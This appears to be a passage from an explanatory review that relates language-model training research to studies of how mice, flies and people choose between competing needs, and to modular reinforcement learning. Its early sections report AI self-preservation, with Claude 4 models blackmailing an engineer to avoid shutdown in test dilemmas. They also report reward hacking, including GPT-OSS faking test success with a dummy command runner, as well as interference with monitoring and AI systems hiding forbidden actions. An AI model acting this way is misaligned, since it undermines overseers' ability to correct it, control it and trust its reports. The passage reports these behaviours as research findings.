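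Removing some of these examples reduced the false denials, and so did adding questions of the same form about real inventions. The added questions work like the paired political requests of López-Ávila and colleagues. Every version of the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. The 250 examples belong to a set of about 11,000 that teach the model to challenge users. Removing the whole set made the model less inclined to contradict people in general.

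Another experiment varied how consistently the data linked a cue to a behaviour. Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that follows 93% of such problems in its training data. When the researchers removed the phrase from all the examples, the trained model never used it. When they removed it from only some, the model sometimes used it, with a frequency that depended on the proportions. Log loss favours this probability mixture when nothing in the prompt indicates whether the phrase will follow.

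Accidental cues can also make a model less capable. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, many prompts use LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and many answers call a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run the library, so it makes up the results. Adding LaTeX to other mathematics questions, without changing their meaning, increased Tülu 3's use of the library by half and lowered its accuracy. Later reinforcement learning that rewarded correct mathematics answers did not remove this behaviour.

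Later training strengthened some accidental behaviours and weakened others, and the researchers could not predict which. Versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all learned the same correlations, although the smallest followed them most consistently.

Putting other text before the prompt did help. Tülu 3 rejected fewer true inventions when example conversations came before the question, even if those examples also showed a model rejecting claims. Part of the cue was apparently that the question stood alone, as it did in training. Anthropic's published system prompts also made failures in Claude models rarer and harder to reproduce, so the problem may be smaller in Anthropic's own apps than in tests without a system prompt.

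### What makes behaviour carry over

Good behaviour can depend on context as much as bad behaviour does. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, examined why Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's safety training consisted of chats without tools, but in the dilemmas the model acted on its own and used tools. The researchers think that in this unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned before safety training, including from stories about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved less when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name.

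Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the AI faced dilemmas similar to those in three tests and did not take the harmful option. Its average rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples using instructions that led the AI to discuss its ethical reasons, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these examples instead reduced the rate to about 3%. The AI made the right choice in both sets, so the difference came from how it explained itself or from some other improvement in the responses.

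Three million tokens of a dataset less similar to the test reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. In the smaller dataset, the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so the AI itself has no harmful action to take. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader automated audit. Training on the test-like dilemmas lowered misbehaviour on the test without a matching improvement on the audit, which made the test a worse guide to behaviour elsewhere.

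To produce the final dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, close to where it had started, so the subject of the advice was not enough by itself to reduce it much. Their interpretation is that training on explanations of why an action is right generalises better than training on demonstrations of the action. The evidence fits this, but the rewriting could have improved the responses in several ways at once, and the researchers say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work.

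Training on non-conversational text also helped. In one set of experiments, documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the improvement from training on constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

More varied settings also helped, though less. The researchers added more varied system prompts and descriptions of unneeded tools to chat-based safety exercises, leaving the users' requests unchanged. Behaviour in the dilemmas then improved somewhat faster during training. This is consistent with the model having treated plain chat as part of the cue for behaving well.

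These methods have not ended misbehaviour. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and had tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey adds that Anthropic increasingly needs to study its models' internals to anticipate how training will affect their alignment.

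Like good behaviour, bad behaviour does not always carry over to new situations. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov used only reinforcement learning to train two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on programming tasks with flawed scoring. They never told the models about the flaws. Both models learned to reward hack, or get high scores by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. In one case, GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success, so every test appeared to pass.

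The habit carried over to some new tasks but not others. Both models cheated more than before on several unfamiliar tests, especially programming tests and those where it was fairly obvious how to raise the score. On other tests they often tried one trick and gave up. In a maze task, for example, they rarely looked for the file containing the scoring rule, although they exploited the rule the few times they found it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of strategies tied to particular situations, along with a weak general tendency to use them. A strong general drive for reward would have produced more even gains across the tests.

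The researchers found almost no broader misalignment. On six tests of behaviour such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, both models scored about zero before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with monitoring, which it had also done before training. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers replicated the 2025 experiment with supervised fine-tuning. However, nearly all the reinforcement learning tasks involved software, and the researchers say that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a more general drive.

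One tentative explanation from Yudelson and Ivanov is that the tasks required many different hacks, so the models learned separate tricks rather than a general tendency to reward hack. Kutasov and colleagues found that variety helps behaviour to generalise, but the two studies varied different things. Anthropic's exercises changed the setting while the right response stayed the same, which makes the setting a poor cue for how to respond. In the reward-hacking tasks, the successful action changed with the setting, so a model had to use the setting to choose its trick. Yudelson and Ivanov did not test the effect of variety directly, and they describe their explanation as somewhat after the fact.

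## How animals alternate between competing needs

The switches described so far mostly depend on something in the network's input, such as a coding template or a formally worded question. Animals can also switch between objectives when nothing around them changes. Hunger and thirst are a convenient test case because an animal that needs both food and water often has to choose which to seek first.

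Aristotle asked whether a person who was equally hungry and thirsty, and equally far from food and water, would stay stuck between them. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, and the puzzle became known as Buridan's ass. Richman, Ticea and colleagues tested the question in mice in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (2023).

### A mouse between two spouts

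Richman and colleagues kept mice short of food and water, held their heads still, and placed two spouts at equal distances from their mouths, one for water and one for salted liquid food. Every few seconds the mouse smelled one of two odours, which signalled either that both rewards were available or that neither was. When both were available, the mouse's first lick determined which it received. The mice continued for hundreds of trials, until they wanted no more of either.

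The 15 mice made long runs of the same choice and then switched suddenly, and their earlier runs did not significantly predict when the next switch would come. A strict ranking of needs would instead have led them to satisfy one need completely before turning to the other. Always serving the greater need would have led them to bring the two level and then alternate regularly.

The lengths of these runs fit a process in which the mouse has a constant chance of about 6% of switching at each choice. Runs then average about 16 choices, compared with two if a coin toss decided each choice. The order of the choices shows that the mouse stays with one goal for a while, although the session totals alone could look like a probability mixture of eating and drinking.

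The balance of needs only loosely influenced each choice. The researchers measured a mouse's thirst on each trial by how many more water rewards it collected before it stopped, and measured hunger the same way. Mice chose water more often when they were thirstier than they were hungry. But a mouse's previous choice predicted its next one better than its needs did, and when the needs were roughly balanced, mice repeated their choice more than 90% of the time. Because the researchers inferred present thirst from later drinking, measurement errors could make need look less important than it is.

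No external cue indicated which reward to choose, because the odour and the spouts were the same for both. Mice that ate more in one run did not drink more in the next, which suggests that thirst from the salt in the food did not cause the switches. Mice that moved freely between levers and reward ports also ate and drank in long runs. The switches between eating and drinking therefore seem to come from inside the animal. The spout experiment offered no intermediate option, so it cannot show whether a mouse would ever aim between two targets, as animals sometimes do.

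### Brain activity before the choice

If the mouse holds a goal between trials, its brain activity should reveal its next choice before the odour arrives. Richman and colleagues recorded from many hundreds of neurons at once in each of seven mice, using four probes passing through regions from the frontal cortex to the midbrain. They analysed activity in the one second before each odour, when the mouse could not know which odour would come next or when.

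About 20% of the neurons carried information about the coming choice. They were spread across many regions, with more information in the hypothalamus and midbrain than in the cortex. Together, the recorded neurons predicted the choice accurately, and about equally well whether or not the previous trial was rewarded, so their activity was not just an after-effect of the last drop of food or water. The mouse's small movements also predicted its choice, but less well than the neurons did.

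To test whether thirst changes this goal, the researchers used light to stimulate thirst-sensing neurons for ten seconds at a time. Identical bursts sometimes made hungry mice switch from food to water and sometimes had no visible effect. Drinking continued for at least ten seconds after the light went off. In another test, the researchers stimulated the neurons while the spouts were out of reach. On average, brain activity shifted towards the pattern that preceded water choices and then slowly returned, so thirst changed the goal even when the mice could not act on it. Each test used only two mice.

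### Random movement in a landscape

Richman and colleagues explain the runs with a model borrowed from the physics of diffusing particles. The state of the brain is a point x that moves over a landscape with three wells, one each for food, water and all other needs. The height of the landscape is

U(x) = −log(sT·w(x) + sH·f(x) + o(x))

where T is thirst, H is hunger, and w, f and o are bell curves centred on the water, food and other wells. The constant s sets how much thirst and hunger count against other needs. Doubling thirst deepens the water well by about log 2, or 0.69, whether the thirst was mild or severe to begin with. In each short time step dt, the point moves by

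−g∇U·dt + n√dt·ε

The first term pulls the point downhill, with a strength set by g. The second pushes it in a random direction, where ε is random noise and n sets the size of the noise. The region the point is in when the odour arrives determines what the mouse does.

The point usually stays near the bottom of a well, which produces a run, but noise sometimes carries it over the ridge into another well. With too much noise the mouse would switch constantly, and with too little it would get stuck. Noise also solves Aristotle's puzzle, because it soon pushes even a point balanced exactly on the ridge to one side.

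The model predicts that waiting makes a change of mind more likely. If needs are equal and the point crosses in either direction at a rate ω, the chance that the mouse makes the same choice after a time t is

½(1 + e^(−2ωt))

A mouse that repeats its choice 90% of the time after ten seconds would therefore do so only 63% of the time after a minute. In the experiment, mice switched more often after longer gaps between choices, as the model predicts. The model also implies that brain activity should predict the next choice poorly just before a switch, when the point is near the ridge, and the recordings showed this too.

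The researchers fitted only three numbers, s, g and n, to the mice's choices. But they also had to multiply the downhill pull by 3.3 to match the stimulation experiments closely. They suggest the few mice in those experiments may have differed from the average.

The researchers also considered whether another part of the brain might force the switches. In a rival model, the noise was too weak to cause a switch, and occasional strong pushes moved the point between wells. The recordings fitted the original model better, but they acknowledge that a rival with irregular pushes would be harder to rule out, and that their probes sampled only a small fraction of the brain.

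### When hunger competes with mating and fighting

The spout experiment always made both rewards available, but Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019), in *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, varied what was available as well as the animals' hunger. They observed 16 male mice in their own cages for 20 minutes at a time, with food, a sexually receptive female or both. Each male was tested well fed, after 18 hours without food and after 48 hours without food. He was also tested twice while well fed but with light stimulation of his AgRP neurons, once during the test and once for 20 minutes beforehand. These cells in the hypothalamus become active when an animal lacks food, and stimulating them makes a fed mouse eat.

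When food was present, hungrier males ate more and spent less time mating, and those whose AgRP neurons were stimulated during the test mated least. Without food, the males spent similar amounts of time mating in all five conditions. Hunger therefore drew them away from the female only when they could eat, so it had not simply weakened their sexual drive or made them save energy. Similarly, a separate group of males that had gone 48 hours without eating fought a male intruder less when food was present during the test than when it was absent.

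Stimulating AgRP neurons throughout the test produces an unnatural form of hunger, because their activity normally drops once food is available. Light stimulation kept them active, and this disrupted the usual sequence of behaviours around a female more than a 48-hour fast did.

The presence of a female reduced the males' eating at every level of hunger, while a male intruder made little difference, perhaps because fights were short and left enough time to eat. At intermediate hunger, males showed moderate amounts of both eating and social behaviour. Second-by-second records show that eating, chasing and mounting were separate acts, though totals over 20 minutes can make them look blended.

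Hunger did not always take priority. When Burnett and colleagues put subordinate males into a dominant male's cage, only one ate as many as five pellets while the dominant male was there, even though many were hungry. *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility* (2025) reports that male fruit flies alternated between these activities and also changed their priorities with the circumstances. The paper suggests that the flies switch activities as they satisfy each drive, but notes that the drives might instead fade at different rates.

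### One set of neurons for two rewards

Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, found that hunger changes how dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to signs of a coming reward, rather than activating neurons that deal only with food. They taught mice that one tone meant food was available at one port and another tone meant water was available at a second port. Mice deprived of food then collected the reward on 68% of food trials and 29% of water trials. After water deprivation, the figures were 28% for food and 70% for water.

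Most of the recorded dopamine neurons responded to both tones (72% of 84 neurons in food-deprived mice and 62% of 69 in water-deprived mice). The response was larger for the tone that matched the mouse's current need. In hungry mice, the peak response measured across many neurons was 7.6 standard deviations above baseline for the food tone and 4.6 for the water tone. In thirsty mice, it was 4.4 for the food tone and 8.4 for the water tone.

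Mamaligas and colleagues then used a drug to activate AgRP neurons in mice that had eaten and drunk freely. The average response to the food tone rose from 2.4 to 6.1, while the response to the water tone did not change significantly. If hunger made the dopamine neurons themselves more excitable, both responses would presumably have increased. The researchers therefore think that hunger acts on the signals before they reach these neurons, though they do not know where. Animals, like artificial networks, can use the same neurons for two needs without blending the behaviours.

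### Neurons that subtract thirst from hunger

Richman and colleagues' model has separate wells for hunger and thirst, but some neurons in fruit flies combine the two. In *Coupled Sensing of Hunger and Thirst Signals Balances Sugar and Water Consumption*, Jourjine, Mullaney and colleagues (2016) searched separately for neurons that control feeding and for molecules that control drinking, and both searches led to the same four neurons.

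A hormone that flies release when they lack nutrients makes these neurons more active. Thirst makes them less active because they respond to the concentration of the fly's body fluid, which rises as the fly loses water. Artificially activating them makes flies consume more sugar and less water, and silencing them does the opposite.

González Segarra, Pontes and colleagues (2023), in *Hunger- and thirst-sensing neurons modulate a neuroendocrine network*, found that the four neurons inhibit another neuron, called BiT, which reduces sugar consumption and increases water consumption. Hunger therefore promotes eating by suppressing BiT, and thirst promotes drinking by lifting that suppression.

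This arrangement complicates the picture of two separate drives competing for control. If the activity of the four neurons is simply hunger minus thirst, it would be zero both in a fly that needs nothing and in one that is very hungry and equally thirsty. Other pathways would then have to determine whether the fly seeks anything at all. Hunger also acts elsewhere in the fly. *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* (Devineni and Scaplen, 2022) describes how it makes flies more sensitive to sugar within about six hours and less sensitive to bitter tastes after a day or more.

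A fly whose neurons average hunger and thirst does not necessarily compromise between them in its behaviour. González Segarra and colleagues measured sugar and water consumption in separate tests, which cannot show how a fly that is both hungry and thirsty would divide its time between sugar and water.

A neuron can have opposite effects on eating and drinking without working as a simple see-saw. In *A Single NPFR Neuropeptide F Receptor Neuron That Regulates Thirst Behaviors* (2025), activating a group of fly neurons increased water seeking and reduced feeding. But hungry flies with a defective form of the receptor that marks these neurons also searched less for sugar, whereas a see-saw should have made them search more. Mammals sense hunger and thirst with separate cells, but each type also affects the other need. González Segarra and colleagues cite experiments in which activating AgRP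 (hunger) neurons reduced drinking and inhibiting thirst neurons increased eating.

### How far the comparison with networks goes

A need can serve as a cue, but unlike most cues it changes with the animal's own actions. Each drink makes a mouse slightly less thirsty, so the next drink is less rewarding. The mouse can satisfy both needs by the end of the session by alternating, so its switching is consistent with the single aim of keeping its body in balance. A chat assistant has no such bodily state. Refusing one request does not reduce the value of refusing the next, so with fixed weights on helpfulness and harmlessness it has no similar reason to alternate. Developers can give a network a need as an extra input, as they have with simulated agents, but they must then specify how that need rises and falls.

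Animals and language models also differ in what makes a choice persist. If a model is equally likely to answer or refuse a request, and a user repeats it in many fresh conversations, each reply is an independent draw, and runs of the same outcome average two replies. Within one conversation, earlier replies become part of the input and can influence later ones, but a new conversation starts without them. The mouse's goal, by contrast, persists in its brain activity between trials. Devineni and Scaplen describe a state that even outlasts the activity of the neurons that started it. Briefly stimulating these neurons in male flies leaves the flies more aggressive for at least ten minutes.

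These comparisons are analogies. Richman and colleagues tested their landscape against mice, but they put the wells in by hand instead of training a network to form them. *Neural Networks With Motivation* (Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues, 2021) provides a closer test, comparing a trained network with recordings from the ventral pallidum, a brain region involved in motivation. Three mice had learned that different tones predicted water, an unpleasant puff of air or nothing. Water and air puffs came in separate blocks of trials, but the tone for "nothing" was the same in both.

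The researchers trained a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself, to predict the value of the upcoming outcome. Its inputs were the tone and a motivation signal of +1 in reward blocks and −1 in punishment blocks. The network developed two groups of units, one more active in reward blocks and the other in punishment blocks. Of the 149 neurons recorded in the mice, 55 behaved like the first group and 19 like the second. Most of the others responded in the same direction to reward and punishment.

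Units within a group excited each other and inhibited the other group, so the network could maintain an expectation of the outcome during the delay after the tone. When Shuvaev and colleagues removed the motivation signal, two groups still formed, but their resting activity no longer differed between the blocks, whereas the activity in the mice did. This supports the idea that the brain represents motivation separately from the tone. The evidence that the brain is wired like the network is weaker. Earlier work suggests that the ventral pallidum lacks strong connections of this kind, and the researchers think the circuit may lie elsewhere. The task never offered water and an air puff as competing options, so it tested how a brain and a network represent motivation, but not how either resolves conflicting needs.

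## When animals and people split the difference

The mice at the two spouts could only eat or drink, but an animal choosing between two places to go can also head for a point between them. In *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives*, Sridhar, Li and colleagues (2021) recorded the paths of fruit flies, desert locusts and young zebrafish in virtual reality. Many of the animals first headed between two equally attractive targets, then turned abruptly towards one.

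### From averaging to choosing

The insects moved through a white virtual world containing identical black pillars, which flies and locusts naturally approach. With two pillars, most headed for the midpoint until a fly saw the pillars about 110° apart, or a locust saw them about 90° apart. They then went to one or the other at random. If the pillars are a metre apart, an insect approaching along the midline reaches these angles about 35 and 50 centimetres from the midpoint. Flies can distinguish objects about 8° apart and locusts objects about 2° apart, so poor eyesight cannot explain why they chose so late.

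An insect that kept turning from one pillar to the other could also end up travelling roughly towards the midpoint. The researchers checked headings before the turn and found that the insects were aiming between the pillars. So the insects blended the two goals at first and then chose between them. The main plots leave out the insects that went straight to a pillar from the start, about 30% of the total, but the researchers report the same conclusions when they include every track.

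With three pillars, the insects made two choices in a row. They first headed for the average of all three, then dropped one of the outer pillars and headed between the remaining two, and finally picked one of those.

The zebrafish followed virtual fish that swam side by side. A real fish swam between two virtual fish when they were close together and mostly followed one of them when they were further apart. In another test with three virtual fish, two swam 3 centimetres apart and the third swam 9 centimetres from the nearer of them. The real fish spent about as much time between the close pair as near the third fish. It compromised between the two goals that were close together, but chose between that pair and the distant one.

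### How one mechanism does both

Sridhar and colleagues explain these paths with a model made of units that are either on or off. Each unit represents the direction of one target. Two units whose directions differ by an angle θ affect each other with strength

J = cos(π(θ/π)^ν)

where ν sets how sharply the units are tuned to direction. Active units support each other if J is positive and inhibit each other if it is negative. The units turn on and off partly at random, but they favour combinations with more total support. The animal moves in the average direction of the active units, which changes the angle between the targets and so changes J.

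A simplified calculation that ignores randomness shows why the model both averages and switches. Suppose two targets have n units each. If only one group is active, the total support is n². If both are active, it is 2n² + 2n²J, which is larger as long as J is above −½. With ν = 1, J is the cosine of θ, so the changeover comes at 120°. Both groups stay active below that angle, and the animal heads between the targets, but above it the total support is higher with one group off. Sharper tuning (a lower ν) makes inhibition begin at smaller angles, so at ν = 0.5 the changeover comes at 80°. An animal with sharp tuning therefore commits from further away, which is one possible explanation for the insects that went straight to a pillar.

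With too much noise, the model never commits to a target. Near the changeover, both patterns of activity can be stable, so the turning point varies. A tiny difference between the targets can also decide which one the model selects there. The researchers suggest that this sensitivity helps animals choose the better option.

Without this feedback, adding up the directions would produce different paths. With three targets, for example, the left and right pulls would cancel and the animal would go to the middle one. Feedback also separates the experts in a mixture of experts, but over the course of training, whereas in this model it acts during a single approach.

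With more targets, the paths can branch many times. In the model, every branch point after the first lies on one of a few curves, whose arrangement determines the shape of the path. In many layouts of targets, sharper tuning reduces the number of branch points, which prevents endless indecision.

The experiments measured movement, not brain activity, so they support the general form of the model better than any particular circuit. Averaging also makes sense when the angle between the targets is small. If two targets are 20° apart, a step towards the midpoint makes 98% as much progress towards either target as a direct step would. At 110°, it makes only 57% as much.

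### Reaching before knowing the target

People make similar intermediate movements when they have to start reaching before they know which of two targets is correct. One explanation is that the brain prepares a movement to each target and automatically averages the two. Another is that it plans a single movement as a hedge, because a hand between the targets can still get to either.

The Flanagan Lab tested the first explanation in an experiment published in 2014. An obstacle affected the reach to the right-hand target but did not block the path straight ahead. If people averaged the positions of the targets, they should still have started straight ahead, but if they averaged two planned movements, they should have veered left, because the plan for the right-hand target now included a detour. They veered left, which the lab took as direct support for the averaging of plans.

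Wong and Haith (2017), in *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, objected that a sensible hedge would also veer left, away from the blocked target, because that target takes more effort to reach and carries a risk of collision. They separated the explanations by changing how fast people had to move, since only a slow reach leaves time to correct course once the target is known. The table compares reaches that began at different speeds. A reach succeeded if it hit the right target at the required speed.

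| Initial speed | Success of intermediate reaches | Success of direct reaches | Share of reaches that were intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 cm/s | 74.5% | 48.3% | 75.6% |
| 40–50 cm/s | 34.9% | 44.7% | 15.7% |

People mostly made intermediate movements when these worked better and direct movements when direct ones worked better. If averaging were automatic, there would be no reason to expect this pattern. Giving people less time to prepare did not make intermediate movements more common, as it might have if averaging appeared only in hurried movements. Some participants never made intermediate movements.

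Alhussein and Smith (2021) argued in *Motor planning under uncertainty* that this evidence is incomplete. A task that rewards fast, direct reaches may lead people to pick a target before they move, but it reveals little about how they plan the intermediate movements they do make. In the pair's experiment, 16 people learned to push back against a robotic handle that pushed their hand sideways, one way on reaches to a left or right target and the opposite way on reaches to a central target. The researchers then showed the left and right targets together, without saying which was correct, so that people started towards the middle.

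The measured forces were much closer to those people produced on reaches to the central target than to those on reaches to the two outer targets, which went the opposite way. This is as expected if people planned one movement towards the middle rather than averaging their plans for the outer targets. Alhussein and Smith also redesigned the obstacle test so that averaging would steer the hand closer to the obstacle and a good hedge would steer it away, and the results again favoured the hedge.

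The force test cannot rule out a habit of always aiming at the average position of the targets, because someone with that habit would also plan a single movement to the middle and push back in the same way. The effect of speed and the new obstacle test are better evidence against that habit.

Some researchers still defend the idea of parallel plans. *Action planning and control under uncertainty emerge through a desirability-driven competition* describes a theory in which the brain partly prepares several actions and mixes them according to their value. The mixture could shift when one target becomes less valuable. But the theory is hard to reconcile with the force test, because the plans for the left and right targets contained almost the same push, and no weighting of the two would reverse that push.

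On balance, the evidence therefore favours the hedging explanation. A hedge is useful because information arrives during the movement, an advantage that a blend lacks when it has to serve as the final answer.

### Compromise in moral judgement

People also choose middle options when no further information is coming. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* asked 1,745 people how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. Bombing civilians would bring a quicker surrender and save soldiers on both sides. In one version, 6 million soldiers would die without bombing, while killing 4 million civilians would save almost all of them. The country could also choose a middle option, killing fewer civilians and saving fewer soldiers. Each person judged 21 versions with different numbers, then judged them again after a change in whether the civilians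 supported the war or whether the soldiers had volunteered.

Most people (71%) made compromise judgements in at least one of these two conditions. Another 21% gave the same extreme answer every time, either sparing all the civilians or saving all the soldiers. The remaining 8% gave both extreme answers but never a compromise. Slips of the hand cannot explain the compromises, because 85% of the people who compromised in a given condition did so at least three times.

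The result counts against a theory that an emotional alarm rules out harming bystanders and cannot be weighed against anything else. If that were true of this dilemma, people would switch between the extremes and never choose a compromise. Many earlier studies could not have found compromises because their dilemmas offered only two options, such as pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley or letting it kill five workers.

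The researchers instead propose that people weigh the two values and pick the option that feels most right. The function they fitted to the average answers is close to

√(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

where c and s are the numbers of civilians and soldiers who survive and α is the weight on civilians. When neither group had taken part willingly, α was 0.61. With that weight, the function is highest when 56% of the soldiers survive if each civilian death saves two soldiers, and when 82% survive if it saves seven. The square roots produce compromises because each further life saved in one group adds less than the one before. These figures describe an average, which includes the people who always chose an extreme.

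Someone with one consistent ranking can also flip between extremes, just as a single weighted sum can make an assistant switch. A person who always counts one civilian as worth two soldiers should reject all bombing when each civilian death saves fewer than two soldiers, and choose the most bombing when it saves more. Among the people who flipped in the condition where neither group was willing, 53% never contradicted themselves on the study's consistency test, compared with almost none of the simulated people who answered at random.

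The weight on civilians fell to 0.49 when the civilians supported the war and rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. In a trained network, such a change in the trade-off between two values might look like evidence of separate aims. The researchers attribute it to a single system that takes account of who consented to the war. To show that a network has separate aims, one would also have to show that the new context doesn't contain a fact relevant to a single aim.

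### Whether compromise pays

People can find a compromise right even if it doesn't work well. Researchers have used simulated animals, whose success they can measure, to test how well compromising works. Tyrrell built a simulated world in which a small animal has to find food and water, escape predators, avoid hazards, groom, sleep at home and mate. Its score is the number of times it mates in its lifetime. He used this world to compare several theories of how animals choose actions, including one in which drives compete for control and one in which urges build up like water in a tank.

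The scheme he preferred, an extension of a design for robots, lets every need influence every choice. Suppose there is a hazard to the east and food to the north. Avoiding the hazard might give 10 points to moving west, 9 to north-west and 5 to north, while hunger gives them 1, 6 and 8. Based on avoidance alone, the animal would run west. Adding the points sends it north-west, which totals 15, against 13 for north and 11 for west. A scheme that first picks the most urgent need would leave out the second-best options for the other needs.

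Crabbe tested how much such compromises help in a simpler world with one target and one predator. Either could disappear at any moment, and the predator could strike if the animal came too close. He closely approximated the best move at every point, which could take both the target and the predator into account, and compared it with simple rules.

An animal that ignored the predator did less than half as well as the others. Another animal headed for the target, fled whenever it entered the danger zone, and then headed for the target again. It wasted time zigzagging along the edge, and the optimal strategy beat it by 29.6% on average. The optimal strategy beat a rule of walking around the edge of the zone by only 0.1%. Inside the danger zone, the best move was often to run directly away from the predator.

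Walking around the edge already takes some account of both goals, so the comparison shows that a crude compromise can capture nearly all of the benefit, not that compromise is useless. In earlier work on an animal approaching two targets that might disappear, Crabbe likewise found that the best compromise path was only slightly better than the best rule for pursuing one target at a time.

Crabbe's later chapter, *Compromise strategies for action selection* (2011), again finds that compromise has a surprisingly small benefit, and suggests that the benefit depends on the level of the decision. The best direction for a single step is usually close to one a simple rule would pick, so refining it gains little. A choice between whole courses of action can matter more. In the earlier example of the feeding ground and the water hole, suppose visiting both earns 20 points but loses 12 to travel, leaving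 8. Going to the third place earns 14 and loses 3, leaving 11. Once the animal has decided to go there, its exact path hardly matters, and finding the perfect path could take far too much calculation.

Crabbe also doubts that every intermediate path in nature is a strategy. A female frog that walks between two calling males may do so because her hearing merges the two calls. It is also unclear whether the flies and locusts are following a strategy. If two pillars are a metre apart and the insect starts 2 metres from the midpoint between them, heading for the midpoint first makes a fly's trip about 10% longer and a locust's about 7% longer. Sridhar and colleagues expect insects that go straight to a pillar to decide faster but less accurately. That loss of accuracy would justify the detour, but they had not yet tested this prediction.

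An animal can do well even in Tyrrell's world without choosing each action by a vote among all its needs. In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson gave the simulated animal a ranked list of drives. At each moment, the animal considers only actions that serve the highest-ranked drive the situation triggers. It keeps checking the whole list, so a predator can interrupt a search for food. The animal cannot look for actions that serve several needs at once, yet it outperformed one using the voting scheme that Tyrrell had judged nearly optimal.

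Bryson's explanation is that narrowing attention leaves far fewer options to compare, which makes a good controller easier to design. The two schemes differ in more than voting, so her result does not measure the value of compromise alone. But it shows that an animal with many conflicting needs can succeed by serving one at a time, if it can switch quickly when something more urgent comes up.

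## Artificial agents with several drives

Bryson ranked her simulated animal's drives by hand. An artificial agent can instead learn how to serve its needs by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and learns to favour those that lead to more reward. There are two obvious designs for an agent with several needs. One adds up the rewards for all the needs and learns one set of values from the total. The other has a separate learner for each need and adds up the learners' values whenever the agent acts.

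### Adding rewards or adding values

An action value, Q(s, a), is the total reward an agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. Later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent that adds its rewards r₁, r₂ and so on learns values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over chance events, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The agent then takes the action with the highest value.

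Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed the other design. Each learner i estimates its own values Qᵢ from the reward rᵢ alone, and a central arbitrator takes the action with the largest sum

Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Suppose there is plenty of food to the left, plenty of water to the right and some of each straight ahead, much as in Crabbe's example.

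| Action | Value to the food learner | Value to the water learner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Right | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Straight ahead | 7 | 7 | 14 |

The food learner alone would go left and the water learner alone would go right, but going straight ahead has the highest summed value. It is a compromise action like those Tyrrell wanted for his simulated animals. If each learner reported only its highest-valued action, the arbitrator would have no reason to consider going straight ahead. The computer scientist Humphrys pointed out in 1996 that action values also show how much a learner loses when the agent does something else, and therefore where it can compromise with little loss. Here each learner loses 3 if the agent goes straight ahead and 9 if it takes the other learner's preferred action.

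With perfect learning, the two designs choose the same actions, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But this holds only if each learner's values reflect what the agent will do next. Of two standard methods, Sarsa updates a value using the action the agent actually takes, while Q-learning uses the action the learner itself rates best. Russell and Zimdars found that separate Sarsa learners lead to the best overall policy and separate Q-learners do not.

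### A false compromise

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that combining separate Q-learners can leave an agent waiting forever without collecting a reward. Suppose the agent can collect food, collect water or wait, and collecting either one earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. The food learner gives waiting a value of γ because its calculation assumes that the agent will collect food on the next step. The water learner also gives waiting a value of γ because its calculation assumes that the agent will collect water. If γ is 0.9, the learners' values add up to 1.8 for waiting and 1 for collecting either reward. The agent therefore waits, and because the values are the same on the next step, it keeps waiting. With equal rewards, this happens whenever γ is above one half.

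Waiting has the highest score for this agent, so there is no tie for noise to break. The agent therefore differs from Buridan's ass, to which Laroche and colleagues compare it.

To fix this, they have every learner evaluate the policy that the arbitrator actually follows. If the agent would collect food next, waiting is worth 0.9 to the food learner and nothing to the water learner. The total of 0.9 is less than the 1 the agent would get by collecting food now. They prove that this method leads to the best overall policy if every learner has full information about the situation.

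They also tested it on a simplified version of Pac-Man, with a learner for each of the 75 places where fruit could appear. With γ at 0.9, Q-learners sent the player to the middle of the maze, where it stayed until a ghost came close. Learners that evaluated the actual policy played almost perfectly. Q-learners also did well with γ at 0.4, but at that setting distant fruit counts for almost nothing, and a little random noise in the rewards made their play much worse.

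### Values on different scales

Adding values also requires a common scale. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) simulated a rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf-avoiding learner's rewards by ten, as might happen if a different programmer had written that learner, the rabbit's overall performance fell.

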